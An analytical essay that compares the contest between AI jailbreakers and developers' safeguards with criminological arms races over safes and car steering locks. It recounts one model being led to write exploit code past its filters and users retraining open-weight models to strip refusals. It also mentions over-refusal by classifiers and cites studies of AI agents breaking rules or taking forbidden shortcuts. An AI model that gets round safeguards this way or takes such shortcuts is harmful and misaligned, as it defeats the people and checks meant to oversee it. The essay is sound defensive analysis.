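# AI misuse and safeguards as a criminological arms race

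## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the comparison with crime

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions, write prose and software, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These abilities are as useful to fraudsters and malware authors as to anyone else, so the companies that build the models add safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse. Some users try to get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, which is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. When developers learn of a jailbreak, they may patch it by changing a safeguard to stop it, and some users then look for another.

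For decades, criminologists have studied similar exchanges between safe-makers and safe-breakers, car manufacturers and car thieves, and banks and card fraudsters. Such an exchange is an arms race when it lasts a long time and each side's improvements put pressure on the other to improve. People who work on AI use similar language. In *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Cisco safety researcher Aman Priyanshu predicts a "rat race" between those who break models and those who defend them. The shared metaphor is little evidence that jailbreaks follow the pattern of safes and payment cards. If they do, the older cases are a guide to which safeguards will last, but otherwise anyone who plans around the analogy will plan badly.

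### The layers of protection

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published enough about one model to show how the layers of safeguards fit together. In June 2026 it released the model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

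The innermost layer is refusal training. Before release, developers use human feedback to train the model to decline requests for content it should not produce. Priyanshu told Communications of the ACM that this method became less effective once automated techniques arrived, which is one reason developers now also put filters around the model.

The filters, or classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic writes a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content and trains the classifiers on artificial examples of both. They are meant to block questions about mustard gas, for example, without blocking questions about mustard. Fable 5's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier triggers, an older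 and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

Filters are hard to set because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. A security engineer and an intruder may both search a program for flaws, the engineer to fix them and the intruder to exploit them. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as break-in tests authorised by a system's owner, low-risk dual use, and benign use. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the first two classes. They also block a large fraction of the third and sometimes block the fourth, because Anthropic set them to trigger even on requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This leads to over-refusal, in which ordinary users have legitimate requests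 blocked. In biology, the margin was so wide at launch that most requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to let benign uses through, so safeguards can loosen as well as tighten after a launch.

Monitoring backs up the filters by detecting misuse after the fact. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and attacks that only show up across many requests. A developer that finds misuse this way can close the account, but it is less clear how much that hinders the user. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of underground cybercrime forums, describe an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and requests for help evading bans, much like the older trade around social media accounts. Some of those buyers only want cheap premium access,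 so the trade is an imperfect measure of how many people are banned.

The last layer of safeguards restricts who can use the strongest version. Anthropic blocks high-risk work such as authorised break-in tests in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. It offers Mythos 5 only to approved partners. Anthropic kept this split with its next pair of models in September 2026, limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

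Layered safeguards can work even if no layer is perfect. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and its stated goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, said that if a jailbreak takes enough work, "that deters a lot of people". This argument is as much about offenders' behaviour as about software, which makes criminology relevant.

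### One cycle from discovery to patch

Before Fable 5 was released, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws. They did not find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made some progress towards one in a brief testing period. Most jailbreaks are much narrower and unlock only one behaviour.

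Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the US government. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

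Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities when tested on the same material, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July. The new classifier, however, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, a drawback that the technology news site The Decoder highlighted. Anthropic also opened a programme through which security researchers can submit new jailbreaks. By the release of Fable 5.1 in September, it had reduced false alarms to below their level at Fable 5's launch and had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the new model.

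The 99% figure describes one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier performs against variations on that technique, which worry critics of patching. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, a position paper that draws on the history of cybersecurity, calls such fixes "bandaids" that stop a specific attack mechanism and leave many similar ones open. The Fable 5 patch may be somewhat better, since the company says it targets the behaviour in the report. But nearly all of this account comes from the company, which badly wanted its product back on sale.

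Whether the episode involved a jailbreak at all is disputed. *Feds freaked over Fable 5* (Lyons, 2026) reports the account of Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who says that she was the only outside expert to read the Amazon paper and that the supposed bypass was an ordinary short request. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that fell inside the safety margin. What counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer has chosen to block, so when a developer widens its safety margin, more behaviours can count as jailbreaks. Raw counts of jailbreaks from different models or years are therefore hard to compare, as crime statistics are when a legislature changes the definition of an offence.

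When the person who finds a jailbreak doesn't want to help the developer, it spreads through forums and chat groups. As more people use it, the developer has more chances to notice it, either through its own monitoring or because its staff can read forums too. Hughes and colleagues found users sharing and requesting jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots. After late 2024, users increasingly complained that working methods were hard to find and lasted a week or less. Sharing a jailbreak therefore makes it more dangerous, but probably also means it stops working sooner.

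Anthropic has built the first of those effects into a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. For ease of access, a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

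Because jailbreaks are scored by comparison with existing tools, a jailbreak can lose its value without anyone patching it. The company gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### Hosted and open-weight models

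Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic could withdraw it from every user in a day and return it with a new filter. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot update the copies that people have already taken. Those copies keep their refusal training, but a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Monitoring and account bans do not cover downloaded copies, and filters work only if whoever runs the copy chooses to run them too.

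In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that current models gave minimal actionable information for fraud and cybercrime without advanced jailbreaking. The most useful answers came from two open-weight models that had been retrained to remove their safeguards. The study graded the models' answers but did not follow anyone through to a crime, so it does not establish how much offenders gain from them.

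The forums give some reason to think the gain from open models is limited so far. Users there have turned to sharing established jailbreaks for open models, which Hughes and colleagues describe as "frozen in time". A jailbreak for a downloaded copy never stops working, but the copy doesn't improve, and the study found such models slower, demanding of hardware and generally far worse than hosted ones. Developers and users of hosted models keep responding to each other, but a developer can't update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so its later safeguards protect only later models.

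The security blog Educated Guesswork rates safeguards on hosted models as modestly effective and points out that sophisticated users can switch to open models. Criminologists call this kind of move displacement. They distinguish it from adaptation, in which offenders learn to get around a measure and continue committing the same crime. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) treats displacement and adaptation as the main objections to preventing crime by changing the situations in which it occurs.

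### Who jailbreaks

Many people who jailbreak models are not offenders in any ordinary sense. Hobbyists do it for amusement, curiosity or status, and have communities devoted to it. Researchers and paid testers do it to find weaknesses before malicious users do. This second group includes the Amazon team, the UK institute and participants in bug bounties. Anthropic says Fable 5 underwent thousands of hours of such testing in the weeks before its launch.

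Petty fraudsters and beginners are closer to the offenders that criminologists usually study. On the forums, they ask for free access to "unrestricted" chatbots and for ways to use generated text and images in scams. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the unrestricted tools had helped beginners produce working software. Skilled criminals get more out of AI, but they may not need a jailbreak, because much of what they want is ordinary programming help that a chatbot will give to anyone.

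The forum study does not cover states or serious organised crime, but the best-known reports of AI-assisted hacking almost always involve governments or groups linked to them. An intelligence service has money and patience that a forum user lacks, so a safeguard that makes the forum user give up may only delay the service.

The comparison with crime is limited because much of the evidence on jailbreaks comes from laboratories, where well-equipped researchers attack models, while the history of safe-breaking comes mostly from safes that burglars attacked. Hughes and colleagues consider such laboratory work a poor guide to what the cybercrime underground will adopt. Testers also have different incentives, since they want to find and report as many weaknesses as possible, whereas a thief needs only one that works and has good reason to keep it secret. Evidence from crime forums is limited too,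 because a post does not establish that its author committed a crime.

A jailbreak is also at most one step in an offence. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) repeats the 2021 distinction by the criminologists Hayward and Maas between crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Jailbreaking falls partly into each of the first two categories, because the user exploits a weakness in an AI system, often to use that system for something else.

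### Three questions and a thin literature

Whether the two kinds of race follow the same pattern depends on three questions. The first is who innovates. Hughes and colleagues argue that new attack methods rarely come from the cybercrime underground, which mostly adapts what academics, security companies and governments have made. If that is also true of jailbreaks, much of the innovation in attacks comes from people trying to help the defence.

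A safeguard loses its effect when enough people can get past it. How quickly developers patch jailbreaks is weak evidence of how long safeguards last, because a developer can patch every jailbreak within a week and still face a new one the week after.

The arms race would count as settled, or convergent, once neither side's moves kept changing the level of successful offending, even if jailbreaks still occurred every day. Priyanshu expects both sides to keep outdoing each other. Creo and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, dispute that the race is escalating. Across more than 2 million conversations, they found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations and had not grown more complex over time, while the models' answers had become less toxic. However, they measured the complexity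 of the text, which can be low even in a clever jailbreak.

Few published studies combine criminologists' ideas about arms races with data on jailbreaks, and as of December 2026 none appears to do so fully. The closest is the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, which treats cybercrime as an ecosystem of small start-ups and uses evolutionary economics to examine which new tools survive. Jailbreaks are one of its many topics, and its theory is more about how criminals adopt technology than about how criminals and defenders respond to each other.

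Other recent papers use the vocabulary of criminology or co-evolution but address a different subject. Two of them treat the AI as the offender. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, apply criminological theory to incidents in which AI agents broke rules, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether a note about a human auditor stops models from taking forbidden shortcuts. Two computer science papers borrow the idea of co-evolution as a training method but do not draw on criminology. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack-Defense Co-Evolution for LLM Safety Alignment*, criticise earlier work for studying attacks or defences in isolation, and Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, pit an evolving attacker against a filter that they keep updating.

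The comparison therefore has to draw on separate literatures. The pattern comes from criminological theory and the histories of safes, cars, payment cards and online crime. The evidence on AI comes from mathematical models, experiments, observation of deployed models, criminal forums and markets, crime counts, and developers' own reports of misuse. These sources are not equally trustworthy. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small-scale experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon, and that both these companies and AI developers generally do not share the underlying data.

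## What criminologists say about offenders and countermeasures

The idea of an arms race between offenders and security comes largely from biology. In 1979 the zoologists Dawkins and Krebs described, in *Arms races between and within species*, how an adaptation in one lineage, such as greater speed in a predator, can favour a counter-adaptation in another, such as its prey. If each side keeps adapting to the other, the result may be runaway escalation. One of their examples is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Its hosts have become very good at spotting cuckoo eggs but remain bad at spotting cuckoo chicks, so a defender can be well ahead at one stage of a contest and far behind at the next.

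One side may adapt faster because it has more at stake. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle, because a rabbit dies if a fox catches it, while the fox only misses a meal if the rabbit escapes. In later models, other differences between the two sides easily override this one. For example, the pressure on prey to improve may be weak if predators are scarce.

Even in biology, an arms race need not go on for ever. Dawkins and Krebs list four possible outcomes: one lineage drives the other extinct, one reaches its optimum and so keeps the other from reaching its own, both settle at an optimum that suits them, or the two cycle without becoming stable.

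The other idea that criminologists borrowed, the Red Queen, sounds more pessimistic. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, she tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen used the image in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Van Valen compared how long 25,000 taxonomic groups had lasted and argued that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long periods, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. A group that had survived for a long time was no safer than a young one. Van Valen reasoned that a species' competitors and enemies keep evolving too, so its own improvements don't make it safer for long.

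The science blogger rpg (2010) wrote in *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* that the details of the original Red Queen paper had largely faded, while its broad picture of populations that must keep changing had survived. Criminologists use "Red Queen" in this looser sense, though the original claim is easier to test. Applied to security, the original claim would mean that a lock that has resisted thieves for ten years is as likely to fail next year as one that came out last month.

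In 1988, Lawrence Cohen and Richard Machalek used evolutionary reasoning to develop a general theory of "expropriative" crime, in which offenders take what belongs to others. They treated theft and fraud as strategies that compete with honest work and with each other, so a strategy's payoff depends partly on what everyone else is doing. Bryan Vila and Cohen tested the theory in a 1993 article, *Crime as Strategy*. In 1995, all three argued that evolutionary analysis suits this kind of crime because offenders pass on their methods through culture, which is a system of inheritance. They also called crime control policies "hopelessly static". Ekblom (1999) quotes this criticism with approval in *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*

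Paul Ekblom, then a researcher at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, did most to turn the arms race analogy into practical advice. He compared crime with struggles between predators and prey, microbes and immune systems, and rival armies. In his view, all are long conflicts between opponents who vary, adapt, survive at different rates and pass on what has worked. He thought this similarity was enough for crime prevention to learn from, but he described his 1999 article as "deliberately speculative", and many of its lessons had never been tried.

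### How criminal methods spread

Ekblom (2015), in *Terrorism*, divides evolution into the steps of variation, selection and transmission. In crime, variation means that offenders try different methods, and some do something close to research. Ekblom (1997), in *Gearing Up Against Crime*, reports that police believed car thieves rented new models to look for weaknesses, and mentions 14 kinds of crooked dice that Elizabethan fraudsters apparently developed.

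Selection happens because offenders keep using methods that work and give up those that keep failing, and because the police arrest some offenders, which removes their methods too. Every new lock or alarm changes which methods remain in use.

The arms race differs most from biological evolution in how methods spread. Animals mainly inherit genes from their parents, but an offender can learn a method from a friend or a stranger and pass it on the same day. Ekblom uses Dawkins's word "meme" for an idea that spreads by copying. Some memes are easier to copy accurately than others. Someone with step-by-step instructions for folding a paper boat can reproduce it exactly, whereas someone who has only seen a finished boat has to guess. Many jailbreaks are extremely easy to copy accurately because the method and its instructions are the same piece of text.

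Ekblom argued in 1997 that a few skilled and determined pioneers have effects well beyond their own crimes, because amateurs copy their discoveries. The claim is plausible, but he admitted that his examples were anecdotal and that researchers knew little about how offenders develop new methods or spread them.

Copying a method may still take skill, unless someone turns it into a tool. The 2015 chapter gives the example of software kits that let amateurs produce working computer viruses. A good tool can also speed up invention. Ekblom describes criminals who 3D-printed realistic parts for cash machines to capture customers' card details. When the bank changed the front of the machine, they could quickly print a new shape. Biologists call this the evolution of evolvability, in which a population gets better at producing useful variations.

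Once tools can replace skill, the ability of the average offender is a poor guide to the threat. Ekblom suggested in 1997 that pressure from security and policing might be splitting offenders into skilled specialists and unskilled generalists, but he had no data to test this.

### Why security measures lose their effect

Ekblom wrote that for preventive measures, "eventual obsolescence is not a possibility but a certainty". Taken literally, this claim is unfalsifiable, because any measure that still works could fail later. His account of how quickly measures fail is more useful. He thinks a measure's lifetime depends on which offenders it faces, what resources they have, and how quickly society and technology change. He also expects the period of relief after each new measure to shrink as technological change accelerates.

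A product can also be insecure on the day it goes on sale because its designers ignored or underestimated what criminals could already do. Ekblom calls this design failure, and he reserves "obsolescence" for designs that worked until criminals acquired better tools or techniques. The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. If a tester breaks a new model on its first day with a well-known technique, the safeguard has a design failure rather than a case of obsolescence.

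Large-scale design failure leads to what the criminologist Ken Pease calls a "crime harvest". A company launches a product with little thought for crime, offenders exploit it heavily, and the company then adds the security it left out. The usual example is the early mobile phone. Ekblom notes in *Future Imperfect* that the fix may be a retrofitted device or an inconvenient procedure. He had argued in 1997 that retrofits are never as efficient as security built in from the start. A harvest requires little ingenuity from offenders, so a burst of misuse after a launch is weak evidence of an arms race. It would be better evidence if offenders found a way around the fix.

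In an arms race, either side can gain a temporary lead from what Ekblom calls "breakouts with transient advantage". In the First World War, for example, tanks rolled over trenches and barbed wire until the Germans dug wider trenches, deployed anti-tank shells and developed their own tanks. Fraudsters who discover a loophole may likewise have only a few weeks or months before someone closes it, and Ekblom thinks they probably know this.

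Defenders can also plan for countermeasures to be short-lived. In the Second World War, the Allies introduced a radio navigation aid for bombers, expecting the Germans to take six months to counter it, because they thought six months of use was worth having. A patch that lasts only two months may likewise be worthwhile if the harm it prevents in that time outweighs the cost of building it and the burden on legitimate users.

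How far a breakout spreads depends on how similar the targets are. If every house in a neighbourhood has the same alarm, a burglar who learns to defeat one can defeat them all. Ekblom compares this to a disease spreading through fields planted with a single crop, as potato blight did. A fixed and visible defence also gives attackers time to study it and choose when to attack. The Maginot Line, which France built to keep the Germans out, failed because the Germans went round the end of it.

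A hosted model is a very uniform target because most of its users face the same safeguards, and anyone with an account can probe them. But the developer can change those safeguards for everyone at once, which the car manufacturers Ekblom had in mind could not do. The uniformity of hosted models is therefore most dangerous after someone discovers a jailbreak and before the developer patches it.

The car manufacturers faced what Ekblom calls field obsolescence, in which new products are secure but older, insecure ones stay in use. An army can scrap all its obsolete weapons if the government pays for new ones, but private owners replace their cars when it suits them. In 1997 Ekblom put the half-life of the British car stock at 10 years. Britain introduced steering locks slowly, for instance, which left thieves with plenty of older cars to steal. Insurance delays replacement further by shielding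 owners from the cost of theft, and Ekblom describes this as a significant block on selection pressure. Downloaded copies of open-weight models resemble those old cars, but they don't wear out, so they go out of use only if people find something better or lose interest in them.

Many changes in the balance between offenders and those trying to stop them come from outside the contest. Ekblom gave the example of shops in 1997. Small shops with staff behind a counter had brought theft close to the lowest level anyone could expect, but theft rose when supermarkets replaced most of them. Owners tolerated this for a while because sales were so high, but eventually they hired store detectives and installed electronic tags. *Future Imperfect* describes a smaller case, in which public buildings used unusually shaped bolts to protect their fittings until mail-order catalogues began to advertise a spanner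 that could grip a bolt of any shape. Both the supermarket and the spanner helped thieves, but other people had introduced them for ordinary commercial reasons.

### How defenders can keep up

If security measures wear out, defenders can try to make them last longer and replace them sooner. Ekblom's broadest advice is to develop new prevention methods faster than offenders adapt to old ones. Most of his specific remedies follow from the weaknesses above.

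Ekblom recommends varied defences over uniform ones. A burglar who does not know which lock or alarm the next house has cannot rely on one trick, and a method that works on one house is less useful on others. Ekblom also suggests combining different types of measures, as doctors combine antibiotics. For example, a product might be made harder to steal, easier to identify and harder to resell.

Official standards can reduce variety if they require everyone to install a particular lock. Ekblom prefers performance standards, which specify what a product must withstand. One of his examples is a lock that must resist 20 kg of force and 20 minutes of expert picking. Manufacturers can then meet the standard in different ways, so offenders have no single design to learn. Manufacturers also cannot escape responsibility by building only to the minimum specification.

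To deal with old stock, he recommends products that owners can upgrade cheaply. A builder could fit door frames that accept stronger locks later, so owners would pay for those locks only where crime made them necessary. Software makers can upgrade their products much more easily, because they can send an update to every user.

The last remedy is a pipeline, in which defenders prepare the next measure before the current one fails. Ekblom says credit card and pay-television companies have developed this approach well. Mondex, an experimental 1990s electronic payment scheme, planned to bring out a new smart card chip every two years to stay ahead of offenders. A pipeline needs steady funding, which is hard to secure when organisations prefer to spend after a disaster.

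Ekblom also proposes ways to slow offenders' learning. Defenders can save a few measures for emergencies, so that opponents get little chance to study them. They can also look for safeguards that are hard to defeat even for an attacker who understands them, such as encryption that takes enormous computing power to break. Safeguards that depend on attackers' ignorance are more vulnerable, because a method for defeating them can spread over the internet.

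The biological analogy supports opposite advice about how much pressure to put on offenders. Doctors often prescribe a full-strength course of antibiotics to kill bacteria before they can evolve resistance, and Ekblom suggests that sudden, complete security measures may likewise stop offenders from learning. Later in the same article, he describes using doses too small to make bacteria adapt, and recommends a comparable "low-level brake" on crime. Either approach might suit some offenders, but a defender can't use the comparison with medicine to choose between them.

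Defenders may also be slower than offenders to copy what works. Ekblom, in *From the Source to the Mainstream Is Uphill*, describes prevention projects that did well under favourable conditions but disappointed when ordinary police forces and councils tried to repeat them. Staff changed jobs before building much expertise, and their organisations did not reward analysis or risk-taking. A council may take years to discover that it copied the wrong part of a successful project, while a thief usually finds out quickly that a method is bad.

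The evidence that Ekblom's remedies work is mostly analogy and individual cases. Good evaluations are rare even in areas where governments spend heavily, such as counterterrorism. A review cited in his 2015 chapter found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 accounts of anti-terrorist strategies. Variety and quick upgrades are sensible ideas, but Ekblom does not measure how much time either one gains for defenders.

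### Displacement and adaptation

When a security measure gets in their way, some offenders give up, and others turn to an easier target or another method. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps*, a guide for police analysts, describes this switching, known as displacement, as a threat that is possible but far from inevitable. Reviews find that many preventive programmes cause little or no displacement, and when it does occur, it seldom cancels out the benefit. Crime sometimes also falls among places or targets that a measure was not meant to protect, an effect known as diffusion of benefits.

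Adaptation takes longer and involves offenders as a population. After a measure has been in place for some time, the original offenders may find new weaknesses, or new offenders may exploit changed opportunities. The guide's main example is British credit card fraud, which fell after banks, police and the government acted together in the mid-1990s, then later rose again. But much of the later rise came from the growth of internet shopping, so new technology contributed at least as much as thieves finding ways around the original measures.

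Adaptation can take longer than displacement, so a one-year study of a new measure may correctly find that few offenders moved elsewhere and still miss the adaptation that comes in the fifth year. Ekblom suggests that criminologists who favour this kind of prevention became so sensitive to the charge of displacement that they neglected the longer term.

With AI, adaptation would mean that users as a group had found other ways to get the same forbidden answers some months after a patch. Displacement is hard to measure because individual developers can rarely follow people from one service to another. Adaptation is easier to study because researchers can retest the same safeguard against whatever attacks are current.

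### Objections to the evolutionary account

Unlike natural selection, burglars can plan ahead. In natural selection, each change has to be useful or at least harmless when it appears, so a species cannot pass through a worse design on the way to a better one. People can accept a temporary setback for a larger gain later. They can also imagine an attack, see why it would fail and drop the idea without trying it.

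Ekblom accepts all of this. He argues that the processes behind the different struggles are closely related but not identical, and that people who plan still produce variations and discard the bad ones, though they do part of this in their heads. This is a reasonable defence of the general idea, but it weakens any attempt to borrow timescales from biology, because an offender who understands how a lock works might defeat it in an afternoon, while bacteria can't adapt until the right mutation occurs.

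Another objection is that most offenders are neither inventive nor persistent. Richard Wright and Scott Decker interviewed active burglars in St Louis who were highly impulsive and often needed money at short notice for debts, drugs or partying. Some seemed to stop themselves deliberating so that they could overcome their anxiety and act. Ekblom replies that enough calculating offenders remain to make designing against them a continuing challenge. A few may be enough if toolkits and copying spread methods as he describes, but if methods spread poorly, the inventive minority will have little effect on the crimes other offenders commit.

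This objection also limits how far Ekblom's later work applies. The 2015 chapter concerns terrorists, whom he describes as highly motivated and sometimes persistent over years or generations. He contrasts them with casual criminals, who rarely move from an easy opportunity to one that is harder, riskier and less rewarding. His conclusions about terrorists may hold for a state-backed hacking group, but they are a poor guide to someone who gives up after trying two jailbreaks.

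Ekblom concedes in the 2015 chapter that evolutionary thinking cannot reliably forecast terrorists' specific next moves. He takes some comfort from the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who argues that general patterns in evolution can be predictable and testable even when the course of events is not.

A more serious problem is that the theory can fit almost any trend. Ekblom and Pease (2014), in *Innovation and Crime Prevention*, interpret the fall in crime across the Western world in the 1990s as a temporary advantage for preventers, due notably to better vehicle security. On this reading, a rise in crime would mean that offenders had adapted. Unless someone specifies in advance how long a temporary advantage should last, neither a fall nor a rise in crime can count against the theory. Ekblom and Pease also warn that recorded crime is a poor measure of these trends, because a single label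 such as "car theft" covers methods that change over time.

### Three possible outcomes

The theory is easier to test against a clear description of where an arms race might lead. The three outcomes below differ in how the level of harm, and the resources needed to contain it, change over several rounds of move and countermove.

Ekblom explains that a race can reach a settlement, in which the level of successful offending stops shifting, when neither side gains by doing more. Potential victims stop adding security once it costs more than the losses it would prevent, and offenders stop improving their methods once the extra effort outweighs the extra gain. For example, a shop that loses £500 a month to theft has no financial reason to hire a guard for £1,000 a month. Offending may settle at a high level, or close to zero if the offence dies out.

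When an arms race cycles at a stable level of harm, new criminal methods raise the harm and new countermeasures lower it, but it stays within the same range and costs about the same to contain. This is the Red Queen's race in its popular sense. Ekblom points out that crime might grow unchecked if defenders stopped developing new countermeasures, even though the race can look futile.

Escalation means that each round increases either the harm or the resources needed to contain it. More sophisticated attacks may be a symptom, but they don't establish escalation, because defences may improve just as quickly with few extra resources. Simple attacks can also do growing damage if more people use them. Creo and Castro Fernandez's finding that jailbreak attempts had not become more complex is therefore only indirect evidence against escalation.

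Trade-offs can stop an arms race from escalating. A faster cheetah would have to be so light that it risked injury from its prey and could not protect its catch from hyenas. Over-refusal may limit AI safeguards similarly, since a developer that keeps tightening its filters will eventually drive away legitimate users. Ekblom believes that any balance in crime is provisional, because a new technology or even a lucky series of arrests can upset it. A quiet year might reflect such a balance or just the low point of a cycle, and telling which requires a record of several rounds.

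### Six predictions for jailbreaks

Ekblom developed his account before today's chatbots existed, but it implies six patterns that data on jailbreaks could confirm or contradict.

1. Few people innovate and many copy. Most jailbreaks in circulation should descend from a small number of originals. The prediction fails if most successful users invent their own methods independently.

2. Safeguards lose their effect over time, and they lose it faster when they are uniform and visible. If a developer leaves a safeguard unchanged, the attack success rate against it should rise as new methods appear, especially if many people face the same safeguard and can see when it triggers. An unchanged safeguard that held for years against determined attackers would be strong evidence to the contrary.

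3. Displacement is partial. When a developer blocks a method or closes accounts, some users should give up, so misuse elsewhere should rise by less than it falls on the protected service. An equal or larger rise elsewhere would contradict this.

4. Old stock stays exposed. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded should remain vulnerable to jailbreaks that newer models resist, and a substantial number of people should go on using them. If users quickly abandon old models, the exposure matters much less than it did with cars.

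5. New technology upsets temporary balances. Large changes in the success of attacks or safeguards should cluster around new capabilities, such as models that can automate the search for jailbreaks. If success rates drift steadily and barely respond to such changes, outside disturbances matter less than Ekblom thinks.

6. Quick, varied upgrading slows offenders. Where developers patch quickly and use several different kinds of safeguard, working jailbreaks should become scarcer, more expensive or shorter-lived than where developers patch slowly and rely on one kind. If attackers find replacements just as easily in both cases, the main remedy in Ekblom's theory does not work for AI.

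## How past races between criminals and security turned out

### Safes

Criminologists usually illustrate the arms race with the safe. Ekblom, drawing on 1996 work by the criminologist Neal Shover, describes how burglars took up diamond-tipped drills and thermic lances, which burn through metal. Safe-makers turned to manganese steel, layers of copper that conduct heat away, and later internet-connected alarms. The burglars' best tools came from industry, so safe-makers had to keep up with engineers who were developing tools for legitimate uses.

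As safes grew stronger, cashiers became the easier target, and robbers forced them to give up the combination. In the 1870s, American banks responded by starting to install time locks, which nobody can open before a set hour, even with the combination.

Defenders seem to have won the race against safecrackers. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Expect offenders to react* cites Shover's view that technology brought a lasting respite from safecracking, which was once common and is now very rare. Better safes probably explain part of the decline, since with each improvement burglars needed more equipment, skill and time inside the building. But shops and employers also hold less cash than they did when they paid wages in notes, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to stronger safes. Cash machines, which still hold plenty of cash, are a partial exception, and gangs in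 Germany and the Netherlands have repeatedly blown them open.

### Steering locks

The evidence on cars is much better, because police counted thefts before and after each change. In *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, Webb (1994) compared three countries that introduced steering locks at different speeds. A steering lock stops anyone without the key from turning the wheel, so a thief who starts the engine still can't drive away.

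West Germany moved fastest to require anti-theft devices on vehicles. From July 1961, new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles had to have one, and owners of existing vehicles had until the end of June 1962 to fit them. In 1963, thieves took 20% fewer motor vehicles than in 1960. A Home Office study had earlier reported a 63% fall for cars alone, but the German figures it used included motorcycles in 1960 and excluded them in 1963.

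By 1980 the annual number of thefts was twice the 1960 level, but this doesn't show that steering locks had become obsolete, because mopeds and motorcycles accounted for 70% of those thefts. A steering lock does little to protect a machine that a thief can wheel or lift away, and the regulations exempted the slowest mopeds. For cars and other vehicles with at least four wheels, the theft rate kept falling through the 1970s. Moped and motorcycle theft then dropped sharply after West Germany introduced a helmet law, and Webb found no sign that the thieves went back to cars.

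In Britain, only new cars got steering column locks, starting with new models in 1970 and extending to all new cars in 1971. The locks protected the cars that had them, and new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles to 5.1%. But many thieves switched to older cars, whose risk of theft nearly doubled, and thieves took 42% more vehicles in 1973 than in 1969.

Only 37% of London's cars had the locks in 1973, and researchers expected 81% to have them by 1980. At that rate, the share of cars without the locks would halve every four or five years, faster than the ten-year half-life that Ekblom later gave for British cars in general. Quality was also a problem. London police reported in 1971 that traffic officers could overcome many of the new locks when they needed to move illegally parked cars, and blamed the lack of central testing like West Germany's.

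The national theft rate did not fall as the locks spread, but it rose only slowly in the 1980s, from 169 to 204 thefts per 100,000 vehicles. Over the same decade, thefts from inside vehicles doubled. Owners also recovered a shrinking share of stolen cars, which suggests that the locks deterred joyriders more than professionals, who sell the cars or break them up for parts.

American manufacturers also fitted the locks only to new cars, from 1969. In 1974, cars with the locks made up nearly 58% of cars on the road but 45% of stolen ones. That comparison overstates the locks' effect, because older cars are often easier to steal for other reasons, such as where their owners park them. The national theft rate fell until 1983 and then grew rapidly.

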